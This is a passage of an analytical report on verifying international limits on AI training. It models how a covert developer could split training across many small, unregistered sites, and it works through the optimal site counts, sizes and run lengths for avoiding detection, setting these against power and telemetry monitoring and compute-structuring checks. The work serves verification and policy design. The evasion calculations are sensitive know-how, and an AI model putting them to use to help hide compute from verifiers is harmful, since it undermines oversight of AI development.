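The sites could also differ in size, with one large site and several small ones around it, for example. A site of size s has an exposure of h(s)/s per H100e, which is lowest at s*. Total exposure is therefore at least C·h(s*)/s* however C is divided, and it reaches that minimum only when every site has size s*.

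With the number of sites fixed at twenty, equal sizes are still best for the evader as long as b is above 1. In the example, replacing twenty sites of 500 H100e with ten of 750 and ten of 250 raises the size-dependent exposure from 0.20 to 0.25 and the detection chance from 33% to 36%, because the larger sites gain more exposure than the smaller ones lose. If b were below 1, the evader would want its sites as unequal as possible, which in the limit means a single site.

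Real sites would probably be unequal, because buildings and power connections come in whatever sizes the evader can get. The verifier may also see some places better than others. If k is twice as high in one country as in another and b is 2, an evader with sites in both does best with half as many chips at each site in the country with the higher k. Equal sites are a natural assumption for a model because, when all locations are alike, they give the evader the lowest detection chance of any division.

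### Do many sites give themselves away?

The sources disagree about what happens when an evader splits the computing across many small sites. Rahman expects the number of sites to expose the project. Baker and colleagues partly agree, since they think whistleblower programmes and chain-of-custody checks, which follow chips from one holder to the next, could be effective even if developers split their work over relatively small clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search to fail as facilities shrink.

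They agree that very small sites are nearly invisible from outside, so k·s^b in the model is close to zero for those sites. Their disagreement must therefore be about a.

The Scher draft sets a registration threshold of 16 H100e. An evader who keeps every site at the threshold needs 625 sites for 10,000 H100e. By coincidence, Rahman also arrives at 625 sites, each just under the threshold, for a run the size of Llama 3.1-405B, the large model that Meta released in 2024. With the example's values of k and b, the size-dependent exposure is 0.00001 per site and 0.006 across all 625, and the rest of the total exposure comes from the floor.

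| Assumed floor a | Equivalent in leaks | 625 sites of 16 H100e | Best division of 10,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | One person per site, 0.33% a year | 99.8% | 33%, with 20 sites of 500 |
| 0.001 | One person per site, 0.033% a year | 47% | 12%, with 63 sites of about 160 |
| 0.0001 | One person per site, 0.0033% a year | 7% | 4%, with 200 sites of 50 |

The leaks column gives the yearly chance that an insider reports the site, set to produce the floor over three years if each site had one insider and no other fixed exposure. At a floor of 0.01, the verifier will almost certainly detect at least one of the 625 sites, as Rahman expects. At 0.0001, it will probably find none, as Koopmanschap and Barten fear. Neither paper estimates the floor, and these two values differ by a factor of 100.

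In all three rows the evader would be safer with sites larger than 16 H100e. On this curve, 16 is the best size only if the floor is about 0.00001. The reason to stay that small is legal, though the floor may also be lower for such sites because they look lawful to the people who work there. If illegal sites of 500 H100e have a floor of 0.01, 625 unregistered sites are safer for the evader than twenty illegal ones only if their floor is below about 0.0006, a sixteenth as high.

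### A floor that shrinks

The floor may not be constant. Koopmanschap and Barten write that smaller facilities employ fewer people and have a lower public profile, "leaving fewer traces". If they are right, part of what the model treats as fixed also shrinks as sites get smaller, and a floor estimated for one size of site will be too high for smaller ones.

How much this matters depends on how fast the traces shrink as sites get smaller. Suppose, as in the example, that a site of 500 H100e has an exposure of 0.01 from people and paperwork. If exposure were the same at every size, the chance of detecting at least one of the 625 sites would be 99.8%. If it fell with the square root of size, each site of 16 H100e would have an exposure of 0.0018 and the chance would be 68%. If it fell in proportion to size, each would have 0.00032 and the chance would be 19%. In that last case there is no floor,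 and the evader gains from every further split.

A proportional decline is an extreme case, because even the smallest site needs a lease and a person with a key. The truth for sites of 16 H100e probably lies between that case and a constant floor, but a range from 19% to 99.8% gives the verifier little guidance.

Part of the dispute may also come from assuming different kinds of evader. Rahman's view that whistleblower programmes work far better against non-state evaders than against states implies a high floor for a company and a low one for a government. With 625 hidden sites, a company could then be almost sure to fail while a state could expect to succeed.

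### How many sites a violation needs

Even a high floor does little against a project with few sites. Rahman calculates how many sites an evader needs for training runs of several sizes if each site stays just under 16 H100e and the run lasts about two years. His counts already include the extra chips needed to split training across sites. The table combines these counts with the three assumed floors.

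| Training run | Sites needed | a = 0.01 | a = 0.001 | a = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | 2 | 2% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| 10^25 operations | 34 | 29% | 3% | 0.4% |
| The size of GPT-4's | 101 | 64% | 10% | 1% |
| The size of Llama 3.1-405B's | 625 | 99.8% | 47% | 7% |
| 10^26 operations | 4,706 | over 99.9% | 99% | 40% |

An evader can reach the Scher draft's limit with two unregistered sites, and the verifier is very unlikely to find either under any of the three floors. At 10^26 operations, the argument from the number of sites is strong unless the floor is close to 0.0001. Rahman's counts are least certain for the largest runs in the table, because they extrapolate from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model to hundreds or thousands of copies.

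A rule that forces the evader to use more sites raises the overall chance of detection at any given floor. Rahman proposes that clusters should also have to register if their chips hold more than a set amount of memory, and he estimates that an evader would then need about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality. Going from 625 sites to 3,125 of the same size would raise the detection chance from 47% to 96% at a floor of 0.001, and from 7% to 29% at 0.0001.

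### What a find is worth

The chance of finding at least one site overstates the verifier's success most when the sites are very small. With 625 sites and a floor of 0.01, the verifier finds about six on average, or 1% of the evader's capacity. Rahman notes that some recent training methods continue uninterrupted when individual sites drop out, so he recommends that inspectors act on the whole suspected network at once rather than site by site. He also warns that a regulator who finds one site below the threshold may be unable to prove that it belongs to a distributed training run.

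If the evader loses only the site that is found, the best number of sites changes completely. The average share of capacity lost is then p(s), the detection probability of one site, which always falls as sites get smaller. In the worked example, the evader loses 98% of its capacity on average with one site, 2% with twenty and 1% with 625. An evader facing this weaker response would split its capacity as finely as it could afford to. The floor limits splitting only when the discovery of one site threatens the others.

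### A floor for a whole programme

Research on nuclear proliferation offers a precedent for a detection floor. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) modelled a race between technologies that help states hide weapons programmes and technologies that help others find them. They assumed that the chance of detection never falls below 10%, however far the hiding technologies get ahead, because monitoring might always uncover something. They call this assumption "arguably pessimistic". They calculate the chance of at least one undetected programme in a decade as 1 − e^(−R), where R is the expected number of such programmes. This has the same form as the formula for P, but they warn that real decisions to build weapons are not independent events.

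Their floor applies once to a whole programme, whereas *a* applies to every site. A 10% floor for the whole programme adds an exposure of 0.105, however many sites there are. In the worked example, it would raise the detection chance at twenty sites from 33% to 40%, and twenty would still be the best number. If each site had a 10% floor, the evader would do best with six sites, and the verifier would have a 73% chance of finding at least one. An estimate of how often secret programmes come to light therefore cannot be used as a value for *a* without knowing how many sites those programmes had.

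Allison and Herzog report that raising their detection floor from 10% to 15% halves the modelled risk in the scenarios with the fastest AI progress. The formula they print does not support this. It makes risk proportional to one minus the floor, which falls from 0.90 to 0.85, so the risk falls by about 6%. A floor of this size on a whole programme is a weak safeguard when every other means of detection has failed.

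### Could anyone measure the floor?

In *additional research for plan a*, a list of open questions that followed its *Plan A*, the AI Futures Project writes that further effort could significantly improve its analysis of covert projects. The floor would be a good place to start, but the values that matter are small probabilities, which take many trials to measure.

Suppose a verifier equips N test rooms with undeclared chips and ordinary staff, runs them for as long as a real project would last, and counts how many the authorities notice. If each room has an exposure of a, the chance that none is noticed is e^(−N·a). To be 95% confident that the floor is below 0.01, the verifier needs 300 rooms with none noticed. It needs 3,000 for a floor below 0.001 and 30,000 for one below 0.0001.

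A trial of 300 rooms could at least help distinguish a floor of 0.01 from one of 0.001, since it would produce three reports on average in the first case and most likely none in the second. But it would measure the behaviour of ordinary employees in a country that allowed the trial, and the result would not carry over to staff a government had picked for loyalty.

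## When sites share staff, suppliers and networks

The totals so far assume that sites are independent, but sites in the same project rarely are. One firm may supply all the servers, one crew may look after several buildings, and sites that train the same model have to exchange updates. These connections change both the chance that the verifier finds any site and how useful it is to find one.

### Limits that hold for any kind of dependence

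However the sites depend on each other, the chance P of finding at least one of them lies between two limits:

largest single p ≤ P ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ.

P, the probability of finding at least one site, cannot be smaller than the detection probability of the most exposed site, because finding that site is enough. It cannot be larger than the sum of the sites' detection probabilities, because the sum counts an outcome twice if the verifier finds two sites in it. If the sum is above 1, the upper limit is 1. For 100 sites at 1% each, the limits are 1% and 100%.

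| How the finds depend on each other | Chance of finding at least one | Average number found, when there is any find |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier finds all 100 or none | 1% | 100 |
| Independent | 63% | 1.6 |
| The verifier always finds exactly one | 100% | 1 |

In every row, the verifier finds one site on average. The top row would describe a verifier who has a 1% chance of obtaining a supplier's list of all hundred addresses and no other way to find a site. The bottom row would describe one who can always follow one delivery van to one of those addresses, but never a second.

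When the total exposure is small, assuming independence can greatly overstate the verifier's chance of detection but can understate it only slightly. In the worked example, with a floor of 0.01 and b = 2, each of the twenty sites has a detection probability of just under 2%. The chance of detecting at least one site can then be anywhere from about 2% to 40%, and it is 33% if detections are independent.

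Most real connections between sites push P towards its lower limit, because whatever exposes one site tends to expose the others too. If half of each site's 1% chance of detection comes from a supplier who will expose either all hundred sites or none, the chance of finding at least one drops from 63% to 40%.

Uncertainty about the floor has the same effect. With 625 sites of 16 H100e, the verifier's chance of finding at least one was 99.8% at a floor of 0.01 and 7% at a floor of 0.0001. If the verifier thinks these two floors are equally likely, its chance is the average, 53%. Averaging the floors first and then compounding over 625 sites gives 96%, which is wrong because all the sites share the same floor. A government that has picked loyal staff for one site has probably done so for the others.

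### A risk that hits the whole project

Some events expose every site at once, however many there are. A defector may bring the full list of addresses, or an audit may uncover the purchase of all the chips. Let c be the chance of such an event, and assume that it is independent of the risks at each site. Then

P = 1 − (1 − c)(1 − p)^n.

With c = 0.2, the verifier's chance of detecting at least one of 100 sites, each with a 1% chance of detection, rises from 63% to 71%. It rises because c comes on top of the 1% at each site, whereas the supplier in the earlier calculation accounted for part of that 1%.

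The shared risk adds −ln(1 − c) to total exposure once, regardless of the number of sites, as the detection floor for a whole programme does. For c = 0.2, it adds 0.22. The evader in the worked example still does best with twenty sites, but its total exposure rises from 0.40 to 0.62 and its chance of detection from 33% to 46%. Even with perfectly hidden sites, an evader's chance of detection is at least 20%.

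Money is one source of shared risk. Rahman estimates that the hardware for a training run the size of Llama 3.1-405B, spread over unregistered sites, would cost about $441 million, and argues that private purchases on this scale are easy to detect in a market economy. Location checks built into chips would be another source, because the verifier could trace sites directly from the locations the chips reported, and would be warned if thousands of chips stopped reporting. Today's chips lack these checks, and Rahman notes that they cannot be added later to many chips already in use.

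Sharing staff can reduce the chance that a verifier finds a first site. Suppose one maintenance crew served every site and accounted for half of the floor in the worked example. That half would then count only once for the whole project. The evader would do best with about 28 sites, and the chance of detection would fall from 33% to 25%. But a verifier who reaches one member of that crew may uncover the whole project.

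### What the evader loses after a find

P treats the discovery of one site as the end of the project, while the earlier calculation of lost capacity assumed that the evader loses only that site. Most cases should fall between the two. Let q be the chance that a found site leads the verifier to all the others (in the model of leaks, the same letter stood for an insider's yearly chance of talking). If each find is a separate opportunity of this kind, the chance that the verifier uncovers the whole project is

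1 − (1 − q·p)^n.

Suppose each of 100 sites has a 1% chance of being found, and each found site independently has a 20% chance (q = 0.2) of holding a clue that exposes the rest. The chance that the whole network is exposed is then 18%, compared with 63% when any find exposes everything. If the sites all kept the same sort of records, so that either every site held a useful clue or none did, the chance would fall to 0.2 × 63%, or 13%, because finds after the first would add nothing.

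An evader can also lose part of its capacity without losing all of it. It loses a particular site if the verifier finds that site, or finds another one that leads there. The average share of capacity lost is therefore

L = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q·p)^(n−1).

At q = 1 this becomes the formula for P, and at q = 0 it equals p. The next table shows how the best number of sites changes between those extremes, again with 10,000 H100e, a = 0.01 and b = 2.

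| Chance q that a found site leads to the rest | Best number of sites for the evader | Average share of capacity lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 33% |
| 0.2 | 23 | 9% |
| 0.05 | 30 | 3.5% |
| 0.01 | 46 | 1.7% |
| 0 | As many as possible | Close to 1% |

The best number of sites hardly changes until q falls to a few percent, so an evader gains from splitting very finely only if finding one site almost never leads to others. The loss, however, falls quickly as q falls. A shared risk c multiplies the surviving share by 1 − c in every row, so it does not change the best number.

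A verifier with a limited budget could either raise the floor, making every site easier to find through its staff and paperwork, or raise q by following up each find better. On the assumed numbers, doubling q from 0.2 to 0.4 raises the average loss from 9% to 16%, even after the evader adjusts its number of sites. Doubling the floor instead raises the loss to 13%, so better follow-up is slightly more effective.

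Models of terrorist networks contain a similar probability. *A review of mechanistic and data-driven models of terrorism and radicalization* (2019) covers one in which the authorities identify a member and then expose each of that member's direct contacts with some fixed probability. The network's organisers want to balance secrecy with easy communication among members. If the authorities nearly always expose the contacts, the best compromise is a star, in which every member deals only with one central person. If they seldom do, it is better for all members to be in direct contact with each other.

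In a network of twenty members, where each contact has a 20% chance of being exposed, a member who knows all the others exposes 3.8 of them on average. An outer member of a star network, who knows only the centre, exposes 0.2. The model counts only these direct exposures, however. Investigators who reached the centre of a star would question that person about the other eighteen members, so the model overstates the safety of a star.

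### What a found site proves

Under the Scher draft, an undeclared building with 500 H100e is a violation by itself. A site below the 16 H100e threshold may be lawful when considered alone, so to act against the project, inspectors have to show that the site's chips were training a model together with chips elsewhere.

Training is the easier of the two to show, provided that inspectors can put instruments on a running site. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a data centre's power draw and looked for the rhythm of repeated training steps. With a meter that takes at least two readings a second, their method caught at least 96% of training runs whose operators claimed to be serving an existing model but did not try to disguise the power draw, with a false alarm rate of 1%. Of the eight ways of hiding training that they then tried, one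 escaped detection in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87% of such runs. Hiding in this way also forced the operator of a small run to use between 93% and 267% more computing for the same result.

These results come from simulations and concern only telling AI training apart from running finished models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cautions that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation.

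Readings from the chips are more specific. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded power, temperature, memory use and similar counters during 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip. Their classifier separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguised jobs, which were of kinds it had not seen before. If the evader owns the site, the method also needs chips that the evader cannot tamper with, because the evader could otherwise switch off or falsify the counters.

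Neither method shows that two sites belong together. Two rooms look much the same whether they are training one model together or two models separately. To show the connection, inspectors need documents, computers or people. Scher (2026) observes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that researchers benefit from writing down their ideas and experiments, so a search of properties, files and computers will often find a paper trail. Scher is writing about banned research, and a room of servers that people visit only for repairs may hold much less paper than a laboratory. But Rahman also expects that inspecting a single site can yield evidence about the wider operation.

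How useful that evidence is also depends on how quickly inspectors can act on it. A run that tolerates the loss of a few sites can continue while inspectors read the files from the first, and the evader can use that time to close the others. Scher proposes that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, approve search warrants, and that searches happen at short notice so that nobody inside the country can warn the target. If the host government runs the project, it can refuse consent to the judge or delay the search, and q may be close to zero. If a company runs the project in a country that cooperates, q could be high. Nobody has estimated q for either case.

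### Finding the links between computing jobs

A verifier can also search for connections directly, without first finding a site. The most developed proposal concerns rented capacity. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) examines customers who split a large training run into smaller cloud jobs to keep each below a reporting threshold, a practice it calls compute structuring. The jobs may run one after another, each continuing from the partly trained model left by the last, or in parallel with occasional exchanges. A customer may also disguise training as another kind of work.

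The method assumes that fewer than ten cloud providers can support frontier training, that each provider knows its customers' identities, and that providers share records of large jobs with each other or with a regulator. Only the record sharing needs much political change.

The first sorts jobs by three measurements: total operations, operations per second, and the bandwidth between servers. A job above the limit on all three counts as training, and a job above only one or two counts as potential training. The limit on total operations is set well below the legal threshold because a large run can be split into many smaller jobs. For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10^24.

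The second step adds together one customer's suspect jobs if they run one after another, or if they run at the same time and exchange more than a set amount of data. An inspector looks at the customer if a combined total exceeds the legal threshold or the combined speed would be enough to train a frontier model within three or four years.

Suppose the evader in the running example rented its twenty blocks of 500 H100e and used them for 116 days to reach 10^26 operations. Each block would perform 5 × 10^24 operations, five times the limit on a single job, so the first step would flag all twenty. The second step would add them up to 10^26 if they were in one customer's name and exchanged enough data, but would not add them up if they were in twenty unrelated names. Scher and Thiergart recommend in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that a verifier assume a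 provider's many customers may all work for one actor.

Seferis and Fist argue for their method but ran no experiments. Their case against sequential splitting is strong, since ten jobs in a row contain as many operations as one long job. They also argue that disguising a job can only add activity, not remove the computing that training needs. That holds for operations, but low-communication training does reduce the bandwidth needed.

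They concede that the method fails if the parts can train almost without exchanging data. The experiments they cite had cut communication about 500-fold on four groups of eight chips, and they expected even a thousandfold cut to leave a detectable flow at frontier scale. Rahman is less hopeful about monitoring traffic. He calculates that unregistered sites could exceed 10^25 operations with less than 40 megabits per second each, slower than an average American home connection.

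The two views are compatible because they concern different observers. Forty megabits per second is about 430 gigabytes a day. A cloud provider that sees a job that looks like training also sees this flow, and training jobs normally have little reason to send data outside. An internet company sees only one busy line among millions. Seferis and Fist's proposal is therefore much more effective against rented capacity than against chips in the evader's own buildings, where nobody else knows what the line is connected to.

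The evidence is mixed on whether providers of rented capacity can detect a training run split among them. Kryś and colleagues (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, think that providers will struggle to detect a run split among them in parallel unless they share information, and that customers could probably mask the pattern of exchanges between the parts. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that classifiers become less accurate when a run is spread over several providers. Rahman and Tajdari regard their classifier as the missing foundation for the first step, identifying training jobs, but it mistook about 3% of other jobs for training. At that rate, a provider with 10,000 non-training jobs would have about 300 false alarms, in addition to any alarms triggered by customers who train models lawfully.

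One advantage of connections for the verifier is that they can far outnumber sites. If every site exchanges updates with every other, twenty sites have 190 connections and 625 have 195,000. If the verifier has an independent one-in-10,000 chance of noticing each connection, it would almost certainly notice at least one among 625 such sites, even if the floor were 0.0001 and it had only a 7% chance of finding a site in any other way. If all the updates passed through one central site, there would be only 624 connections, and the total chance would rise from 7% to just 12%, because each connection would work like a small addition to the floor.

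A training run also has to keep using its connections. *Network Detection Theory and Performance* (2013) describes covert groups as most vulnerable during occasional bursts of contact, and gives the example of the September 2001 hijackers, whose distant members stopped using their links after coordination meetings. By contrast, Kryś and colleagues report that INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet, synchronised every 38 minutes.

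### The comparison with split bank deposits

Seferis and Fist took the word "structuring" from banking. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, and some customers split their deposits to avoid the report. According to FinCEN (2025), the US Treasury's financial crime office, the legal definition covers transactions of any amount, at one or more institutions and on one or more days, if the purpose is to evade the report. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* makes the splitting itself a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, so prosecutors do not have to prove that the money came from an illegal source. A similar rule in an AI agreement would make a network of small sites unlawful even if every site stayed below the threshold.

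Such a rule would still require proof of purpose. FinCEN says that deposits near $10,000 are not enough alone for a bank to file a suspicious activity report, unless it has reason to suspect evasion. A room with 15 H100e would not be enough alone either, since a university group might own one for ordinary reasons. A verifier also knows less about a room it has not found than a bank knows about its customer, because the bank sees the customer's name and the sequence of deposits.

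The two thresholds also change in opposite ways if left alone, with the cash threshold becoming stricter and the computing threshold looser. Roland (2026), in *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*, reports pressure to raise the cash threshold, which dates from 1970. Inflation has lowered its real value since then. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that the computing needed for a given level of AI ability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations could be matched two years later with about 10^25, so a fixed computing threshold would let through more capable models every year.

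## What splitting costs in computing power and time

The calculations so far assume that twenty sites of 500 H100e train a model as fast as one building of 10,000, but split training wastes some of the chips' work. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* points out that low-communication methods change how developers can use computing capacity but do not reduce how much they need. An evader who splits training across sites therefore needs more chips for the same result, which increases the risk of detection.

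### What Rahman's simulator calculates

Rahman published a simulator of split training with his 2026 paper. Its inputs are the number of sites, the capacity and memory of each, the speed of their internet connections, the size of the model and the length of the run. Its main output is the number of useful operations, which is how many a single cluster would need for the same training. The efficiency factor is the number of useful operations divided by the number the chips perform.

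The factor is the product of several losses. The sites train separate copies of the model and average them from time to time. Exchanging updates infrequently wastes 2 to 10% of the work in Rahman's cases, and compressing the updates wastes about 1%. Averaging usually wastes far more, because copies trained on different data drift apart. After that loss alone, between 15% and 90% of the work remains.

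| Sites | Efficiency factor | n^(−0.3) | Capacity needed, compared with one site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 1.3 times |
| 7 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 1.7 times |
| 34 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 2.7 times |
| 101 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 3.9 times |
| 625 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 6.6 times |
| 2,880 | 0.42 | 0.09 | 2.4 times |
| 4,706 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 2.5 times |

In the first five rows, the capacity an evader needs grows roughly as n^0.3. From 7 to 625 sites, the number of sites grows 89-fold and the factor falls 3.9-fold, and 89^0.3 is about 3.8. The third column shows how closely this curve matches the figures. Rahman does not fit a curve to them, and this one only summarizes five points from runs that differ in size as well as in number of sites.

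In the last two rows, each pair of sites splits one copy of the model, and the factor is about five times what the curve predicts. An exponent of 0.3 is unreliable beyond several hundred sites.

The efficiency factor leaves out a second loss, which Rahman lists separately. A small site has too little memory for a large model, so a big split run ends up training a small model on far more data than suits its size. The run over 625 sites performs 3.8 × 10^25 useful operations, but a single cluster could match the resulting model with 1.2 × 10^25 by keeping model size and data in proportion. By the same measure, the run of 10^26 over 4,706 sites is equivalent to 2.1 × 10^25, and going from 34 sites to 625 less than doubles the evader's effective computation.

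Rahman thinks this measure is too harsh when the mismatch is modest, because developers often overtrain a small model deliberately so that it takes less computing power to run. But the mismatch is not modest in his four largest cases, where the model is trained on 21 to 51 times the ideal amount of data.

### How far the numbers reach beyond the experiments

Rahman extrapolates from experiments that used at most 16 copies and models of at most 16 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). His cases have up to 250 times as many copies and models 10 to 300 times as large. The largest published run of this kind used 4.8 × 10^23 operations, about 1/200 as many as his largest case. He says his extrapolations typically underestimate the evader's efficiency, and that run did better than he assumed in several respects. But he also assumes, in the evader's favor, that it has enough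 training data, is willing to run for two years, and never has to wait for a slow site.

The averaging loss is based on experiments by Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*. They trained models with one to eight copies and compared the final loss, a measure of prediction error, with that of ordinary training on the same amount of data. With eight copies, the loss was 3.9% higher for a model with 35 million parameters but only 1.1% higher for one with 2.4 billion. With two copies, the larger model did slightly better than ordinary training, so Rahman's factor of 0.80 at two sites may well be too low.

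Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives an estimate more favourable to the evader from the same measurements. It puts the computing needed at 1.5 times as much for eight copies and, by what it calls a naive extension, six times as much for 10,000, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.2. This estimate is not independent of the earlier one, since both start from the work of Charles and colleagues.

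Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, have since tested up to 128 copies, compared with 16 to 20 in earlier work. At 128 copies, a 178-million-parameter model had a loss 16.5% higher than with ordinary training, or 9.7% higher with a new way of combining the copies. These percentages understate the wasted computing, because doubling the computing in the ordinary runs of Charles and colleagues lowered the loss of small models by only about 3.5%. A 16.5% gap is therefore equivalent to more than four doublings.

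| Model size and number of copies | Extra computing, usual method | Extra computing, new method | n^0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 178 million parameters, 128 copies | about 20 times | about 6 times | 4.3 times |
| 512 million parameters, 64 copies | about 5.6 times | about 1.9 times | 3.5 times |

The conversion is rough because the two groups trained on different data, but it shows that an exponent of 0.3 is between the results of the two methods on the larger model and below both on the smaller one. Rahman's models are hundreds of times larger still, and the loss from averaging should be smaller at that size, but nobody has measured how much smaller it is with a hundred copies. The new method also shows that the exponent can fall from one year to the next, so a verifier can't treat today's waste as permanent protection.

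### The wasted work in the model

Let C₀ be the capacity that would do the job in one place, and let g be the exponent, 0.3 on Rahman's figures. The evader needs

C = C₀·n^g

and each site has size C₀·n^(g−1). Total exposure is then

H = a·n + k·C₀^b·n^(1 − b(1−g)).

The first term is the floor, as before. The second depends on site size and falls with more sites only if b(1−g) is above 1. Without waste, b had to exceed 1. It has to exceed 1.25 with g = 0.2 and about 1.4 with g = 0.3. If the evader also cares about the quality of the model, so that the loss from too little memory counts, the exponent g between 7 and 625 sites is about 0.55, and b would have to exceed 2.2. Both figures come from very small sites, though, and sites with hundreds of chips have much more memory.

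In the example with a = 0.01, k = 4 × 10⁻⁸ and b = 2, a project would need 10,000 H100e at a single site. The waste from splitting it raises the size-dependent exposure from 4/n to 4/n^0.4.

| Number of sites | Total H100e needed | H100e at each | Chance of finding at least one, no waste | Chance with g = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 98% | 98% |
| 5 | 16,200 | 3,240 | 57% | 88% |
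| 10 | 20,000 | 2,000 | 39% | 82% |
| 20 | 24,600 | 1,230 | 33% | 76% |
| 37 | 29,500 | 800 | 38% | 73% |
| 50 | 32,300 | 650 | 44% | 74% |
| 100 | 39,800 | 400 | 65% | 80% |

Because splitting is wasteful, the evader now does best with about 37 sites instead of 20. With 20 sites, each would have to hold 1,230 H100e instead of 500, which would make it much easier to see. The evader therefore gains by shrinking the sites further, even though the total number of chips grows. At 37 sites it needs about three times the chips, and the verifier's chance of finding at least one site rises from 33% at the original optimum to 73%.

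With g = 0.2, the best number of sites is 31, the evader needs twice as many chips, and the chance is 56%. The two readings of the same experiments therefore give chances that differ by 17 percentage points.

Rahman's figures come from sites of at most 16 H100e, and he notes that hardware needs rise much more slowly if sites can be larger. The exponent might therefore be below 0.3, perhaps below 0.2, for an evader with 800 H100e at each site. However, the model leaves out the risk of buying 29,500 H100e instead of 10,000. Earlier calculations could ignore this risk because the number of chips did not depend on n.

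The steepness b matters even more when splitting is wasteful. The next table uses the same floor of 0.02 and the same 90% chance of finding a single site of 10,000 H100e as the earlier comparison.

| Assumed b | Best number of sites and chance of a find, no waste | The same with g = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 site, 90% | 1 site, 90% |
| 1.5 | 15 sites, 59% | 5 sites, 89% |
| 2 | 11 sites, 35% | 15 sites, 66% |

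At b = 1.5, splitting is nearly useless, because the evader would buy 62% more chips and run five sites to lower its risk by one percentage point. If the waste is as large as Rahman calculates, a verifier who could establish that b is about 1.5 or less would have little reason to worry about dispersal among sites of this size.

Waste also strengthens the earlier result that larger projects are easier to catch. Without waste, least exposure was proportional to C. With waste, it grows as C₀^(1/(1−g)), or C₀^1.43, so doubling a project's useful capacity multiplies its least exposure by 2.7. In the worked example, an evader who needs 20,000 H100e of useful capacity has a 97% chance of being detected, compared with 55% without waste. An evader who accepts a 10% risk of detection can have about 1,700 H100e of useful capacity, compared with 2,600 without waste.

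### Fewer sites for longer

An evader short of chips can also run them for longer. Suppose that a site of size s has a constant yearly exposure r(s). If n sites run for T years, total exposure is n·T·r(s), and the work they do is W = n·s·T chip-years. Total exposure is therefore

H = W·r(s)/s.

T has dropped out, so for a given amount of work only the size of the sites matters.

Wasted work tips this balance towards long runs. Only a fraction n^(−g) of the total work is useful, so at a given site size, an evader who needs a fixed amount of useful work has an exposure proportional to n^g. Doubling the length of the run lets the evader cut the number of sites by a factor of 2.7 instead of 2, which reduces site-years by about a quarter.

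The one-off risks of buying and installing chips act in the same direction. Suppose that setting up a site of 500 H100e adds an exposure of 0.01 and that each year of running it adds another 0.01. The table compares three ways of doing the same useful work with g = 0.3.

| Length of run | Sites | H100e needed | Exposure from running | Exposure from setting up | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
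| 4.5 months | 162 | 81,000 | 0.61 | 1.62 | 89% |
| 1 year | 40 | 20,000 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 55% |
| 2 years | 15 | 7,500 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 36% |

The slow project needs less than a tenth as many chips as the fast one. A patient evader with few chips is therefore harder for the verifier to catch, and anything that forces the evader to hurry helps. However, assuming a constant detection risk per site may understate the evader's chance of being caught during a long run, because staff leave over the years and investigators can build on earlier leads.

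### How long a run can usefully last

The evader cannot stretch the run indefinitely, because chips and training methods improve in the meantime. Rahman takes his time limit from *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022). A developer who wants the best model by some deadline D can start today or wait for better chips, better algorithms and a bigger budget. If these together make the speed of a new run grow at a rate u a year, a run that starts at time S achieves a result proportional to e^(uS)·(D − S). That is largest when the run lasts 1/u years, where u is the sum of the three yearly growth rates. A developer planning a longer run would get a better result by D by starting later.

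Rahman applies the formula twice.

| Yearly growth | Present conditions | Under an agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Computing per dollar | 1.37 times | 1.06 times |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3 times | 1.5 times |
| Spending | 3.5 times | 1.03 times |
| Longest useful run | 4.5 months | 740 days |

His site counts all use the second column. He took its growth rates from correspondence with the people who drafted the Scher agreement, so the rates are guesses about how well an agreement would work. The limit depends mostly on the rate of algorithmic progress, which accounts for over four-fifths of the total growth. If an agreement stopped that progress altogether, the formula would allow a run of more than eleven years. A successful ban on AI research thus gives a patient evader more time, although it also keeps the evader from doing more with the same chips.

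The shorter limit can also be disputed. Epoch AI's own update puts the longest sensible run at 8.6 months, with a range from 6.1 to 14.2. It leaves out budget growth, on the grounds that developers can add new chips mid-run, and this omission explains nearly all of the difference from Rahman's 4.5 months. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* tests the theory against actual runs. One reply to it concedes that developers mostly weigh the gain from further training against the disadvantage of a late release, but still defends an upper limit of about a year.

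Unlike these developers, a hidden evader cannot buy better hardware later or spend a growing budget if the controls on new chips hold. Only algorithmic progress then remains in the calculation, and at 50% a year the limit becomes about two and a half years. Waiting also risks discovery, since hidden chips can be found while they sit idle. Both points favour starting early and running for a long time.

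Rahman's conclusions survive a much shorter run only for his larger cases. He argues that his cases would still exceed the relevant thresholds by wide margins in six months, but the same sites do a quarter of the work in a quarter of the time. The two-site case would therefore fall from 1.3 × 10^24 useful operations to about 0.3 × 10^24, well under the Scher draft's limit. The 34-site case would still reach about 2.5 × 10^24.

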